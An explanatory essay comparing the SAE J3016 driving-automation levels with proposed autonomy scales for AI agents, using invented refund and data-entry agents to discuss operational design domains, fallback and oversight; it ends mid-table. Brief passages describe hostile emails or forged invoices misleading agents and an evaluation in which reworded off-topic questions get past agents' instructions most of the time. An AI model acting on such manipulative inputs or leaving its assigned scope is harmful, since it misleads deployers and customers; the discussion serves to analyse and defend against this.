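# Are the differences between driving automation and AI agents overstated?

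## The driving levels, their use for AI agents, and the objections

SAE J3016 is a technical standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0, where a human does all the driving, to Level 5, where a system can drive wherever a typically skilled human could. SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, automotive and commercial-vehicle industries, first issued it in January 2014. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, April 2021). The level numbers are also used outside engineering. For example, *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026), a consumer explainer, assumes that Waymo's driverless taxis are Level 4.

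Writers on AI agents have adopted similar scales. An AI agent is software, now usually built around a large language model, that plans and carries out a series of actions on someone's behalf (looking up records, sending messages, running code) without a human directing each step. Anyone who deploys an agent, regulates it or is harmed by it will want to know how much of the work a human still does, which J3016 describes for cars. Critics object that software work differs too much from driving for the same approach to apply. The strength of that objection depends largely on which agents they have in mind and which parts of J3016 a writer borrows, since the standard contains much more than its six levels.

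### What J3016 sorts, and how

J3016 defines terms but imposes no requirements, so a car cannot violate it, and a feature is not unsafe merely because it falls short of the definition of Level 4. SAE International lists four purposes for the standard: to clarify the human driver's role, if any, while the automation runs; to settle which systems a given law or standard covers; to give engineers a framework for specifications; and to provide a stable shorthand. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), an interview about that year's revision, compares J3016 to a constitution, with other SAE documents defining more detailed terms for areas such as system architecture and manoeuvres.

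SAE wrote the 2021 edition with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, which publishes a technically equivalent text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), under its own number. Work on a successor to the ISO version began in August 2023, but no newer edition has appeared. In September 2026, the British standards body BSI still listed the ISO version as current but under review.

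The central concept is the dynamic driving task, the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. SAE International divides it into six subtasks: steering; accelerating and braking; monitoring the surroundings; responding to objects and events; planning manoeuvres; and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. The task excludes choosing the destination or departure time. A system counts as driving automation only if it performs some of this task on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking therefore falls outside the levels, because it intervenes only briefly and does not change the driver's role.

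Two more terms complete the scheme. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers designed a system, such as particular roads, speeds, weather or times of day. Fallback is the response to a relevant failure or to leaving the ODD: either a human takes over the driving, or a human or the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. SAE International then assigns levels by five questions about the system:

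1. Does it perform either the steering or the speed control?
2. Does it perform both at the same time?
3. Does it also detect objects and events and respond to them?
4. Does it also perform the fallback?
5. Does an ODD limit where and when it works?

Each of the first four questions builds on the one before, so the number of "yes" answers gives the level, from 0 to 4. The fifth question separates Level 4 from Level 5.

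| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Detecting and responding to events | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system (one each) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
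| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The manufacturer assigns a level to each driving feature, not to the whole car, based on what it designed the feature to do. The design also determines the human's role, so a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on is still the driver.

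In slow freeway traffic, a Level 2 car and a Level 3 car would look the same to a passer-by for most of the trip, but they differ in whether the driver or the system is supposed to notice trouble. A Level 2 feature steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but it cannot recognise some events, so the driver has to watch the road the whole time. A Level 3 traffic-jam feature also watches the road. The person in the driver's seat becomes a fallback-ready user, who may stop supervising but must take over when the system requests it, for instance because a crash scene blocks the road.

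To see the difference between Levels 3 and 4, suppose the person in the driver's seat is asleep as the freeway comes to an end. With a Level 4 freeway feature, this is only a nuisance, because the system alerts the sleeper that the trip needs a driver, gets no response, and brings the car to a minimal risk condition by itself. A Level 3 feature is designed to rely on that person to take over, which the sleeper has failed to do. SAE International applies this distinction strictly, so a feature that can park itself on the shoulder only where the shoulder is free remains Level 3.

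### Three scales for AI agents

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) borrows most openly from the driving levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and write that the SAE scale "can be helpfully adapted" to grade autonomy. Their grades run from A.0 to A.5. At A.2 the principal (the person or group the agent acts for) must stay engaged and be ready to take control at any time, much like a Level 2 driver. An A.3 agent does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. An A.4 agent does everything alone "in certain circumstances", and the principal keeps oversight for when those circumstances do not hold. An A.5 agent has no oversight, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not regard as a desirable goal unless strict conditions contain the system.

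Kasirzadeh and Gabriel kept the six grades, the human's shrinking role and, in the phrase about circumstances, a little of the idea of an ODD. They left out fallback, which changes what the fourth grade means. A Level 4 driving system has to cope when it leaves its ODD, while an A.4 agent leaves that situation to the principal. On this point, A.4 is more like Level 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own summary of Level 4 includes that the driver does not intervene, so the change came from adapting the standard rather than misreading it.

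They also add a measure that J3016 lacks, which they call efficacy. It combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are, on a scale from E.0 to E.5. An agent that can only observe scores E.0 in any environment. An agent with constrained powers in the physical world scores E.3, the same as one with intermediate powers whose outputs take effect only through human intermediaries. J3016 doesn't need such a measure because every vehicle it covers drives on public roads. Agents vary far more in the damage they can do, and their level of autonomy alone doesn't show how much that is.

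Smakman, Soder and colleagues wrote *Levels of Autonomy*, a 2024 workshop paper, to help decide who is liable when an agent causes harm. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, shares several of the same authors and gives the argument at greater length. It starts from two British statutes, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. As Interface reads them, once a vehicle drives itself, liability shifts from the person inside towards the manufacturer or software developer. Interface applies this principle to agents through five levels, which depend on how broad an agent's functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and how freely it can reach outside tools and environments. Users bear most of the liability at the low levels, and developers bear more of it at the high ones. The brief is inconsistent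 about where this shift begins. Its summary puts the start at Levels 3 and 4, but its main text treats users as "in charge" up to and including Level 3. Interface also warns against applying the principle mechanically, because users who expect to escape liability might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly.

Interface took the link between control and responsibility from driving. SAE International is more reserved about that link and calls its own levels "technical rather than legal". Interface has no equivalent of the handover from car to driver. Its open questions include what in an agent should correspond to a car's alert that a human must take over, and what should correspond to steering, accelerating and braking.

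Interface's scale also combines breadth of function with freedom from supervision, which J3016 keeps separate. Agents with broader functions rank higher on the scale, so those with a few narrow tasks sit at Levels 1 and 2. In J3016, a vehicle that follows a fixed route around a university campus can be Level 4, because no one needs to supervise it there. An agent that does one small job unsupervised would fit J3016's levels easily, but it has no obvious place on Interface's scale.

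In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a similar set of levels. They do not cite J3016, and instead credit a 2024 paper by Morris and colleagues on levels of artificial general intelligence. They name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treat it as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability and environment. To illustrate this, they describe how one agent, with the same model, tools and computer, would handle the same request at each level: to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

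Feng and colleagues' levels resemble those in J3016, though they are not based on them, because SAE International also defines levels by intended roles. Feng and colleagues also allow for a case that Interface's scale obscures, in which an agent of modest ability can work autonomously on simple, well-scoped tasks. But because they set the environment aside, their levels have no equivalent of the ODD. They consider the environment only in the "autonomy certificates" they propose, each of which would cover one technical specification in one environment and would need renewal if either changed. Their levels also don't include a fallback to a safe stop. When an agent at their highest level runs into an obstacle, it keeps trying solutions or finds a way around it, and the user's only control is an emergency off-switch.

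All three scales measure "autonomy", a word that SAE International avoids for driving, partly because it obscures whether a system depends on outside help. More important for the comparison, none of the three includes automated fallback, which is the main difference between Levels 3 and 4 in J3016. A valid objection to one of these scales may therefore not apply to J3016's own concepts.

### The objections

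Some of the objections come from the people who built the scales. Others follow from what agents do all day.

- A crash happens at one place and time. Harm from software can spread well beyond the scene, and Interface points to harms that are immaterial, such as violations of rights, or that become visible only over time or at scale.
- Inputs may be hostile: someone can write an email or a web page in order to mislead the agent that reads it. Feng and colleagues warn that the number of possible attack surfaces grows with autonomy.
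- Errors may be silent. A wrong entry in a database leaves no wreck by the roadside, and as Feng and colleagues note, simple errors can compound over many steps when no user intervenes.
- An agent may serve several parties whose interests differ, such as a customer and the company that runs the service. On the supply side Interface describes a "many hands" problem, in which so many firms contribute to an agent that a victim can hardly trace the harm to one of them.
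- Supervision is often not live. A Level 2 driver watches the road as the car moves, whereas an agent's user may see only an occasional request for approval, and Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping".
- Agents have no equivalent of a driving licence or a vehicle approval. Britain's 2024 Act requires authorisation before an automated vehicle goes on the road, and Interface finds no comparable regime, hence no official "seal of approval", for agents.
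- A general-purpose agent offers no obvious unit to classify. J3016 rates one feature with one ODD, while the profile of a single AI model, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe, can vary hugely with the environment and tools around it.

At least one difference favors agents. Interface concedes that vehicles pose "an obvious and direct risk to life", which a bot that copies invoices into a ledger does not. But it also considers breadth itself a problem, because agents that pursue broad, open-ended goals have less predictable outcomes than agents with a few narrow tasks, and call for a different standard of care.

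The objections fit an open-ended agent, such as a general coding agent, which accepts varied goals and chooses its own steps and tools. They may be overstated for a narrow agent, such as a customer-service or data-entry bot, which its designers confine to one workflow with a fixed set of tools, permissions and case types. Two observations support this claim. A narrow agent resembles a bounded driving feature, and robotaxi fleets already rely on remote human staff who do not watch every vehicle.

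## Whether a narrow agent resembles a bounded driving feature

The case for treating a narrow agent like a driving feature has three premises and a conclusion:

1. J3016 classifies driving features, not whole vehicles, and one vehicle can carry several features.
2. A narrow agent has a fixed task, with fixed tools, permissions and case types, much as a feature has a fixed function and ODD.
3. The main objections to the comparison arise from open-endedness, which a narrow agent lacks.
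4. The comparison therefore holds for narrow agents, even if it fails for a general coding agent.

Two invented agents make this easier to test. A refund agent for an online shop looks up a customer's order, pays refunds of up to $100 and escalates everything else to a human. A data-entry agent copies invoices from a company's inbox into its accounting system. Both use a language model to read what people send in, and the deployer (the organisation that puts the agent into service) has chosen each agent's task and permissions.

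### The unit that J3016 classifies

SAE International defines a feature as what a driving automation system does at one level within one ODD. It calls the combination of level and ODD a usage specification, for example "Level 3, in heavy traffic on designated freeways". One car in the standard's examples has adaptive cruise control (Level 1), lane centring (Level 1) and a traffic-jam feature (Level 3). A single system might even deliver features at Levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn, using much of the same hardware and software. A car as a whole therefore has a level only if it is designed to operate without a driver on every trip, because the feature and the vehicle are then effectively the same thing.

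AI products vary in much the same way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agent products as of the end of 2025 and rated them on five levels defined by the user's role, from operator to observer. Within a single product, ordinary chat could rate at the lowest level and a "deep research" function at the upper three. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, ranged from the lower levels while someone was setting up an agent to the highest once the agent was running on automatic triggers.

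Code inspection supports the same conclusion. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored ten applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. One of them, which answers questions about a body of data, had preconfigured tools, a restricted environment and a predetermined flow of steps. Another could run arbitrary code in an unrestricted environment, with no set end to its steps. A rating of AutoGen or the underlying language model would have missed this difference. The three raters agreed least about which actions an application could take, partly because developers add custom tools that are hard to spot. This makes it harder to judge whether an agent is narrow, since that depends largely on the actions available to it.

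The natural counterpart of a driving feature is therefore a model set up for one job, together with its instructions, tools and permissions. For the refund agent, this answers the objection that AI has no obvious unit to classify. It works less well for a general chat product. A driver knows when they have switched on a parking feature, but a user of ChatGPT Agent types into the same box whether the result will be an answer or a series of actions on live websites. Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate which requests have real-world consequences.

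J3016 also sorts features by how much of a trip they cover, and each type has a plausible match in office work.

| Feature type | In a car | In an office |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre-based: one narrowly defined action | Parking | Filling in the accounting form for one invoice that a clerk has open |
| Sub-trip: part of every trip, with a human driving the rest | Driving in a freeway traffic jam | Recommending a repair for a failing computer service, which an engineer then carries out |
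| Full-trip: the whole trip | Carrying a robotaxi passenger from pick-up to destination | Handling a small refund from the customer's request to the payment |

The repair example matches a real agent. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed a team whose agent suggests actions to the engineers who keep services running, and the engineers carry them out. A feature's type also doesn't imply its level of automation. A parking feature may only steer while the driver works the pedals, or it may do everything without supervision.

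The comparison is harder to make for trips. A car's trip runs from an origin to a destination, so it is clear whether a driving feature covers all of it. With an agent, the deployer has to decide what counts as a trip. The data-entry agent completes the whole trip if the trip is entering one invoice, but only part of it if the trip is closing the month's accounts.

The refund agent is closer to a robotaxi with a limited service area than to a sub-trip feature, even though a human finishes the case when a customer wants $250 back. SAE International reserves the term "sub-trip feature" for features that need a human driver during part of every trip, and the refund agent completes small cases alone. However, a taxi service can ask for the destination before the car sets off and decline one outside its area. The refund agent may learn what a customer wants only halfway through the conversation,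 so it will often reach its limits in the middle of a case.

### Who sets the goal

SAE International's J3016 divides driving into three kinds of effort, following a 1985 paper by J. A. Michon. Operational effort means split-second corrections to steering and speed. Tactical effort includes choosing when to overtake and how fast to go. Strategic effort means deciding whether, when and where to travel, and by which route. Only strategic effort falls outside the dynamic driving task, so J3016 measures how independently a system drives and takes the purpose of the trip as given.

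A robotaxi company may automate departure times, routes and even the choice of destination, as long as the automation serves purposes the dispatcher has defined. For example, a robotaxi that moves to a busier district between rides is still following the dispatcher's plan.

The data-entry agent fits this division well. The company decides which suppliers to use, how to organise its accounts and what to do with the invoices. The agent only has to recognise that "total due" is the amount and that the number in the corner is a date.

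The refund agent is harder to classify because most of its job is judging whether customers deserve refunds, while a robotaxi doesn't have to judge whether its passenger deserves the trip. The resemblance depends largely on the shop's written instructions. If the rule is "damaged goods, reported within 30 days, with a photograph", applying it resembles driving under traffic law. If the instruction is to keep customers happy at reasonable cost, the agent has to make refund policy itself. Its tools are equally narrow in both cases, so limiting an agent's tools doesn't ensure that someone else sets its goals.

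Having goals set by people doesn't distinguish narrow agents from open-ended ones either. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier attributed each meaningful decision in a session to the user or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished), while Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). This division is close to the one between strategic and tactical effort in driving, and it appears in an agent that can attempt almost any task on a computer.

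The difference lies in the other 30% of planning decisions, which Claude made. In sessions where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per instruction, compared with about eight when the user kept control of execution. The deployer of a data-entry agent can settle nearly all such decisions before the agent processes its first invoice. The 30% figure may be too low for coding agents in general, because the sample leaves out sessions in which no person interacted with the agent.

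### Whether a fixed workflow is an agent at all

A critic might accept all this but object that the refund agent is an ordinary program that calls a language model. On that view, the comparison holds only because its defenders chose examples that aren't really agents.

The reply has some force, because nobody has settled what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, gives two companies' definitions. OpenAI's covers "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which would include both invented agents. Anthropic's covers "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Whether the refund agent meets that definition depends on how the deployer built it. If ordinary code always looks up the order, then checks the policy, then pays or escalates, the language model directs very little. If the model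 decides which records to consult and what to ask the customer, the same product qualifies. Staufer and colleagues would exclude both examples from their index in any case, because they require agents to handle varied tasks rather than "single narrow functions".

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose autonomy scale adapts the levels of driving automation, count even systems that only execute predefined workflows as agents, and suggest that these may need little oversight. They rate generality separately, so a narrow system need not rank low on autonomy.

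J3016 sets a lower threshold than Anthropic does, requiring only sustained performance of part of the driving. "Sustained" includes responding to external events, so conventional cruise control, which holds a speed whatever the car in front does, doesn't qualify. Adaptive cruise control slows down for that car and qualifies as Level 1, although neither system chooses its own methods or goals.

In office work, this test would exclude a script that copies one spreadsheet column into another. It would include a data-entry agent that copes with unfamiliar layouts and notices when an order number is missing, even if its steps always run in the same order. Pan and colleagues studied a deployment that works this way, in which an agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approval. The agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies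 risks, but it works autonomously within each step.

The dispute over the word "agent" therefore barely weakens the comparison with driving, where a fixed route has never disqualified a system from counting as automation. But it limits what defenders of the comparison can claim. Even if bounded workflows resemble driving features, that is little evidence about systems that direct their own work, which many people now mean by "agents".

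### Whether a narrow agent stays narrow

A refund agent usually runs on a general model that can also write poetry, discuss medicine and draft contracts, and the deployer has only instructed it not to. The agent could still resemble a bounded driving feature, since SAE International allows one system to deliver several features. But a user might get the agent to do other tasks by phrasing a request cleverly, while a passenger can't turn cruise control into valet parking that way.

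*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well written instructions confine a general model. It created 21 single-purpose agents by giving models instructions that listed permitted and forbidden behaviour, then asked the agents exam questions unrelated to their jobs. Across 20 open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters), the agents failed to refuse about 12% of these questions. When another model had reworded the questions to look relevant, the failure rate rose to about 71%.

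Results varied widely around these averages. A large Qwen model refused more than 99% of the plain questions but only 29% of the disguised ones. A Mistral model refused 76% of the disguised ones but also refused about a quarter of legitimate requests. Reminding the models of their instructions helped considerably. Newer models may well do better, as these all date from 2025 or earlier.

An off-topic answer is also a mild failure. A refund agent that solves a chemistry problem has left its task, but it still can't pay out $5,000 if its payment tool rejects anything above $100. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, makes the general point that the underlying model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, while the available tools determine whether that tendency turns into harmful action. Instructions alone therefore narrow an agent only weakly,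 and a deployer who wants the equivalent of a bounded feature also has to restrict the agent's tools and permissions. Even then, the agent can tell a customer that a $250 refund is on its way, since it needs no tool to do so, and the shop may have to deal with the consequences.

These restrictions last only as long as the deployer leaves them in place. Stein distinguishes narrow-purpose tools, which work in a constrained environment (such as sending a payment through one service), from general-purpose tools, which work in an unconstrained one (such as controlling a web browser or running any code). If the shop gives its refund agent a tool for tracking parcels, the agent gains one ability and remains narrow. If the shop instead gives it a browser to check couriers' websites, the agent can in principle do anything on the web that a person with the same logins can do.

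Under J3016, a new level or a new ODD makes a new feature, so the agent with the browser needs a fresh classification. But nothing obliges a deployer to notice the change, and adding tools has become easy. Of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, 20 support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. Writing the tools has become easier too. Stein detected that AI coding agents had helped write 6% of new MCP servers (the small programs that offer tools to agents) in January 2025, and 62% by February 2026.

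An agent that already has general tools can take on new kinds of work without being given new tools. Fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied between October 2025 and April 2026. Running and configuring software rose from 14% to 21%, while data analysis and writing together rose from about 10% to 20%. By the spring of 2026, Claude Code, which its makers call a coding agent, was also doing a good deal of general office work. The data-entry agent couldn't expand its work this way unless someone changed its permissions, which supports comparing it to a bounded driving feature.

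### Objections that remain for narrow agents

The argument also requires that the main objections stem from open-endedness. Some do, since confining an agent to one job makes it easier to classify and predict, and limits the kinds of damage it can do.

A narrow scope only partly protects an agent from hostile input. Stein notes that agents encounter more manipulative instructions when they use the open web, and that they can act on such instructions only if they have a suitable tool. Both points favour narrow agents. But the refund agent reads messages from strangers who want money, and anyone who has the company's address can send an invoice. If a forged invoice is in the usual format, the data-entry agent can enter it in the accounts while doing only the task its deployer gave it.

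Silent errors may even be worse in narrow work. If the data-entry agent reads 3/4 as 4 March when the supplier meant 3 April, it will put every such invoice in the wrong month without crashing. Pan and colleagues found that coding was a rare case in which agents could check their output quickly and automatically, by compiling the program and running its tests. The insurance agent's developers learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. In this respect, an open-ended coding agent is easier to supervise than a narrow clerical one.

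Harm can also accumulate. A limit of $100 per refund caps the loss from one bad decision, but a flaw that affects a thousand customers could cost $100,000 before anyone checks the total. Faulty software shared by a robotaxi fleet can also cause repeated harm, although the first collision is likely to draw attention.

Other objections have little to do with scope. The refund agent stands between a customer and a shop whose interests conflict, however few tools it has. Responsibility is also still divided. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent made with HubSpot's tool as a joint product of HubSpot and the business customer, neither of which fully controls or can see the other's contribution. Neither narrow nor open-ended agents receive any official approval.

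The comparison therefore holds only partly for narrow agents. A refund agent, like a driving feature, has a defined job and defined limits, so J3016's concepts can apply to it. But its mistakes may be less visible than a car's, and the people who send it work may not want it to succeed.

### How many agents are narrow

How widely the argument applies depends on how common narrow agents are, and no one has counted them directly. The closest evidence comes from Pan and colleagues, who interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use between April and November 2025. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore without constraints, and it did so in an isolated test environment with strict automated checks. The teams said they had deliberately given up some capability for control.

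Of the 60 survey respondents who reported how many steps their agent took before a human intervened, 68% said ten or fewer and 47% said fewer than five. Step counts measure supervision more than breadth, because a general coding agent that asks for permission before every edit would have a very low count. Short runs also suggest that many of these systems, though bounded, are closer to driver assistance than to a robotaxi. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks, and they caution against reading the figures as fixed estimates of prevalence.

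The AI Agent Index can't be used to estimate what share of agents are narrow, because its criteria exclude single-function and domain-specific agents. It does show that businesses can build narrow ones. Thirteen of its 30 entries are platforms for automating business tasks, which tend to give agents a more constrained set of actions than consumer products do. On six of the 13, agents often run with no human involvement after a trigger such as a new email. The data-entry agent would run this way if its deployer trusted it to work alone, and each platform could host many such agents.

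Measures of activity, by contrast, show agent use concentrated in software work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by a model) made through the company's interface for outside developers. Software engineering made up nearly half of them, while customer service, sales, finance and online retail each contributed no more than a few per cent. In Stein's data on 177,436 publicly available tools, software work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads.

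These results can all be right, because they count different things. A refund might take three tool calls to find the order, check the payment and send the money. In Anthropic's later study, a typical Claude Code session had about four instructions from the user, each followed by about ten actions on average, or roughly 40 actions. One coding session would then involve as much activity as about 13 refunds. Anthropic itself says that counting tool calls over-represents long runs. Narrow agents could easily be the majority of the systems that businesses have deployed while accounting for a small part of what agents do.

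Narrow agents probably account for a shrinking share of use. Stein sorted tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something, such as a file or a bank balance. Tools that change something grew from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of general-purpose tools for operating a computer or browser. Stein could not observe whether anyone ran the tools after downloading them, but the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code also suggest a shift away from narrow use. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of run length, exceeded by only one run in a thousand, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It fell somewhat after mid-January, and the median stayed at around 45 seconds throughout.

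The best evidence for narrow agents is more than a year old, and the evidence for open-ended growth is mostly newer. One company may well have both kinds of agent, such as a refund agent that answers customers and a coding agent that maintains the refund agent's software. The comparison with a driving feature would help that company describe the refund agent's limits, but it would not cover an engineer's decision to let the coding agent change those limits.

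## Operational design domain: specifying and enforcing where an agent may work

A shop could state its refund agent's limits as an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is designed to work. Under SAE International's definition in J3016, these conditions can include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. One of the standard's examples is a driverless vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. Another is a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day and along one prescribed route.

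Agents need limits for much the same reasons as cars. In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance for the car industry from the University of York, Hawkins traces a vehicle's limits to what it can perceive (a camera may work poorly in low sun) and what it can reliably do (stopping takes longer on ice). Similarly, the refund agent might misread messages in Hungarian, or its payment tool might be unable to refund half an order. SAE International adds that a manufacturer may set limits for business reasons. The refund agent's $100 cap is probably one of these, since refunding $300 is no harder for the agent than refunding $30.

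### How the ODD works in J3016

The ODD is independent of how the driver and the system divide the work. Adaptive cruise control might work only at high speeds, only at low speeds or at any speed, but it is Level 1 in each case because the driver still steers and supervises. A higher level doesn't imply a harder job. Airport shuttles on enclosed courses have run at Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep other traffic out. A Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads needs far more capable technology. SAE International acknowledges that its levels combine these two dimensions into one scale for simplicity, so a usage specification has to state both. Calling the refund agent "Level 4" would therefore convey little unless the specification also stated which refunds it handles.

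Each feature has exactly one ODD, however many variables that ODD contains. ASAM, an association that writes standards for automotive development tools, gives the example of a highway feature that works by day and by night in fair weather. Its single ODD covers both day and night. A feature is inside its ODD only when every variable is within its limits. If the shop designed its agent only for goods it ships itself, a $90 order shipped by an outside seller puts the agent outside its ODD, even though the amount is acceptable and the customer writes in English.

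At Levels 1 and 2, the driver decides whether conditions suit the feature. By definition, a Level 3 or 4 feature monitors and enforces its own limits. It won't engage outside its ODD, and it determines when it is about to leave. Not every change of conditions counts as leaving. SAE International describes a Level 3 highway feature that needs visible lane lines and comes to a short stretch where they have faded. The feature continues by using its digital map and following the vehicle ahead. When the lines disappear again for longer, it prompts the human to take over.

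Self-monitoring is the hardest part of the concept to carry over to agents. A developer can easily specify that an agent handles only simple refunds, but the agent then has to recognise when a refund isn't simple.

### Permissions, policies and tests

An ODD specifies the conditions in which an agent's designers meant it to do what its permission list allows. With only the permission list, the refund agent's payment tool will send $80 to a customer who wrote in Hungarian, even if nobody has checked that the agent understands Hungarian.

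A usage policy also differs from an operational design domain, because it sets rules for how people may use a product and relies on them to comply. A chatbot whose terms forbid its use for medical advice may still answer medical questions. This resembles Level 2 driving automation, where the driver has to judge whether the road suits the feature. A written policy may be enough for an agent that someone supervises throughout, but an agent that works alone needs some way to detect a breach.

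An ODD also differs from a test distribution, the mix of cases on which developers tried the agent. Hawkins recommends using the ODD to design the tests and to judge how well a dataset covers the intended conditions, so developers should define the ODD first. If 95% of a shop's test cases involved shoes, a refund for a lamp could still be inside the ODD, but the shop would have less evidence that the agent handles it well.

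This distinction matters because a common technique, out-of-distribution detection, flags inputs that look unlike a model's training data. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't determine whether the current situation lies within the ODD. Such a detector could flag a badly misspelled request for an ordinary refund, which is within the ODD, and miss a polite, well-written request about an outside seller's order, which is not.

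### Three proposals for AI systems

Writers have proposed ODDs for AI systems in at least three forms, which differ mainly in when anyone checks that a case is inside.

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that general models have too many possible uses for anyone to assess their risks in the abstract. Aviation regulators approve specific aircraft designs for specific requirements, and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf therefore recommends a separate assessment for each intended application. The proposed ODD has five headings: the application, the people involved, the ways a hazard could arise, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and assets such as data and money. An assessment team lists the hazards under each heading and rates them by probability and severity.

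Khlaaf concentrates on risk assessment, which is separate from handling individual cases. A team might use the headings to predict that customers will send the refund agent legal threats, but the agent would need another mechanism to recognise one. Khlaaf's ODD is also broader than J3016's, because protected characteristics and assets describe who or what could suffer harm as well as where the system works. This breadth is useful in practice. For example, because language is a protected characteristic, a shop that restricts its agent to English would have to consider what happens to the customers it leaves out.

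*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) makes the ODD a claim that a test can refute. The paper is a working draft from September, and its first author is a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks. An Agent Reliability Profile describes one deployed agent by its autonomy tier, its ODD, the classes of action it may and may not take, and its control envelope (the safeguards around it). The ODD covers the use case, data, operational scope, customers, jurisdiction and consequences of failure. Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate use cases in finance, from lending to insurance. They drew on J3016 but added the other dimensions because agents can do far more than carry passengers between two points. Their scheme keeps permissions separate from the ODD.

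Under this proposal, an agent should detect when a request, observation, resource or state lies outside its ODD, and then halt, refuse or escalate. For instance, an agent for market research should refuse an instruction to handle margin calls (demands that an investor deposit more money). A testing tool runs scenarios against the deployed agent and measures, among other things, how well it detects the boundary. The bank's claim about the ODD fails if the agent carries on after leaving it. The proposal gives banks a way to test detection but doesn't specify how an agent should achieve it. At the lowest of the proposal's three levels of assurance, the Profile only compiles the bank's own documents and settings, without anyone running the agent, so a bank could publish a precise ODD without knowing whether its agent would detect the boundary.

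Bensalem and colleagues put the check into the running system. They define the ODD as a certified subset of all the states of the world that an agent could reach. Their architecture has three layers:

1. Before looking at the world, the user layer checks the agent's plan against the user's intent, the rules and the user's authority.
2. The operational layer estimates the current state of the world and gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether it lies in the ODD. It also sets how much autonomy the agent has there.
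3. While the agent acts, the functional layer checks that each step stays within safe limits.

Their example is a care-home robot told to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. The operational layer detects that staff have restricted Room 15 for a clinical procedure, so it blocks that visit and allows the others. It also detects that the corridor to Room 12 is poorly lit, which is within the ODD as long as the robot moves slowly. When the ODD check fails more broadly, a fallback policy restricts the plan or hands over to a human.

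Splitting the check this way lets Bensalem and colleagues calculate a guarantee for the whole system. Let p_U, p_O and p_F be the probabilities that the user, operational and functional layers meet their guarantees. The probability that all three do so is at least p_U + p_O + p_F − 2, or zero if that is negative. If each layer works 99% of the time, all three work together at least 97% of the time. The exact probability, which takes more data to calculate, is p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU, where p_O|U is the probability that the operational layer works given that the user layer did, and p_F|OU is the probability that the functional layer works given that the other two did. Nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate these probabilities for agents built on language models, partly because the same instruction can produce a different plan each time.

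The yes-or-no verdict is also based on an estimate of the world. A robot can measure the light in a corridor fairly directly, but a refund agent has to work out from a customer's message what happened to a lamp. If it misreads the message, the verdict will be about the wrong facts.

### An ODD for the refund agent

The table gives a possible ODD for the refund agent, with some invented limits, and shows what kind of check each condition needs.

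| Condition | Inside the ODD | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Logged-in private customer with a US delivery address | Ordinary code |
| Language | English | A language classifier, less reliably for short or mixed messages |
| Order type | Goods the shop sold and shipped itself; no gift cards | Ordinary code |
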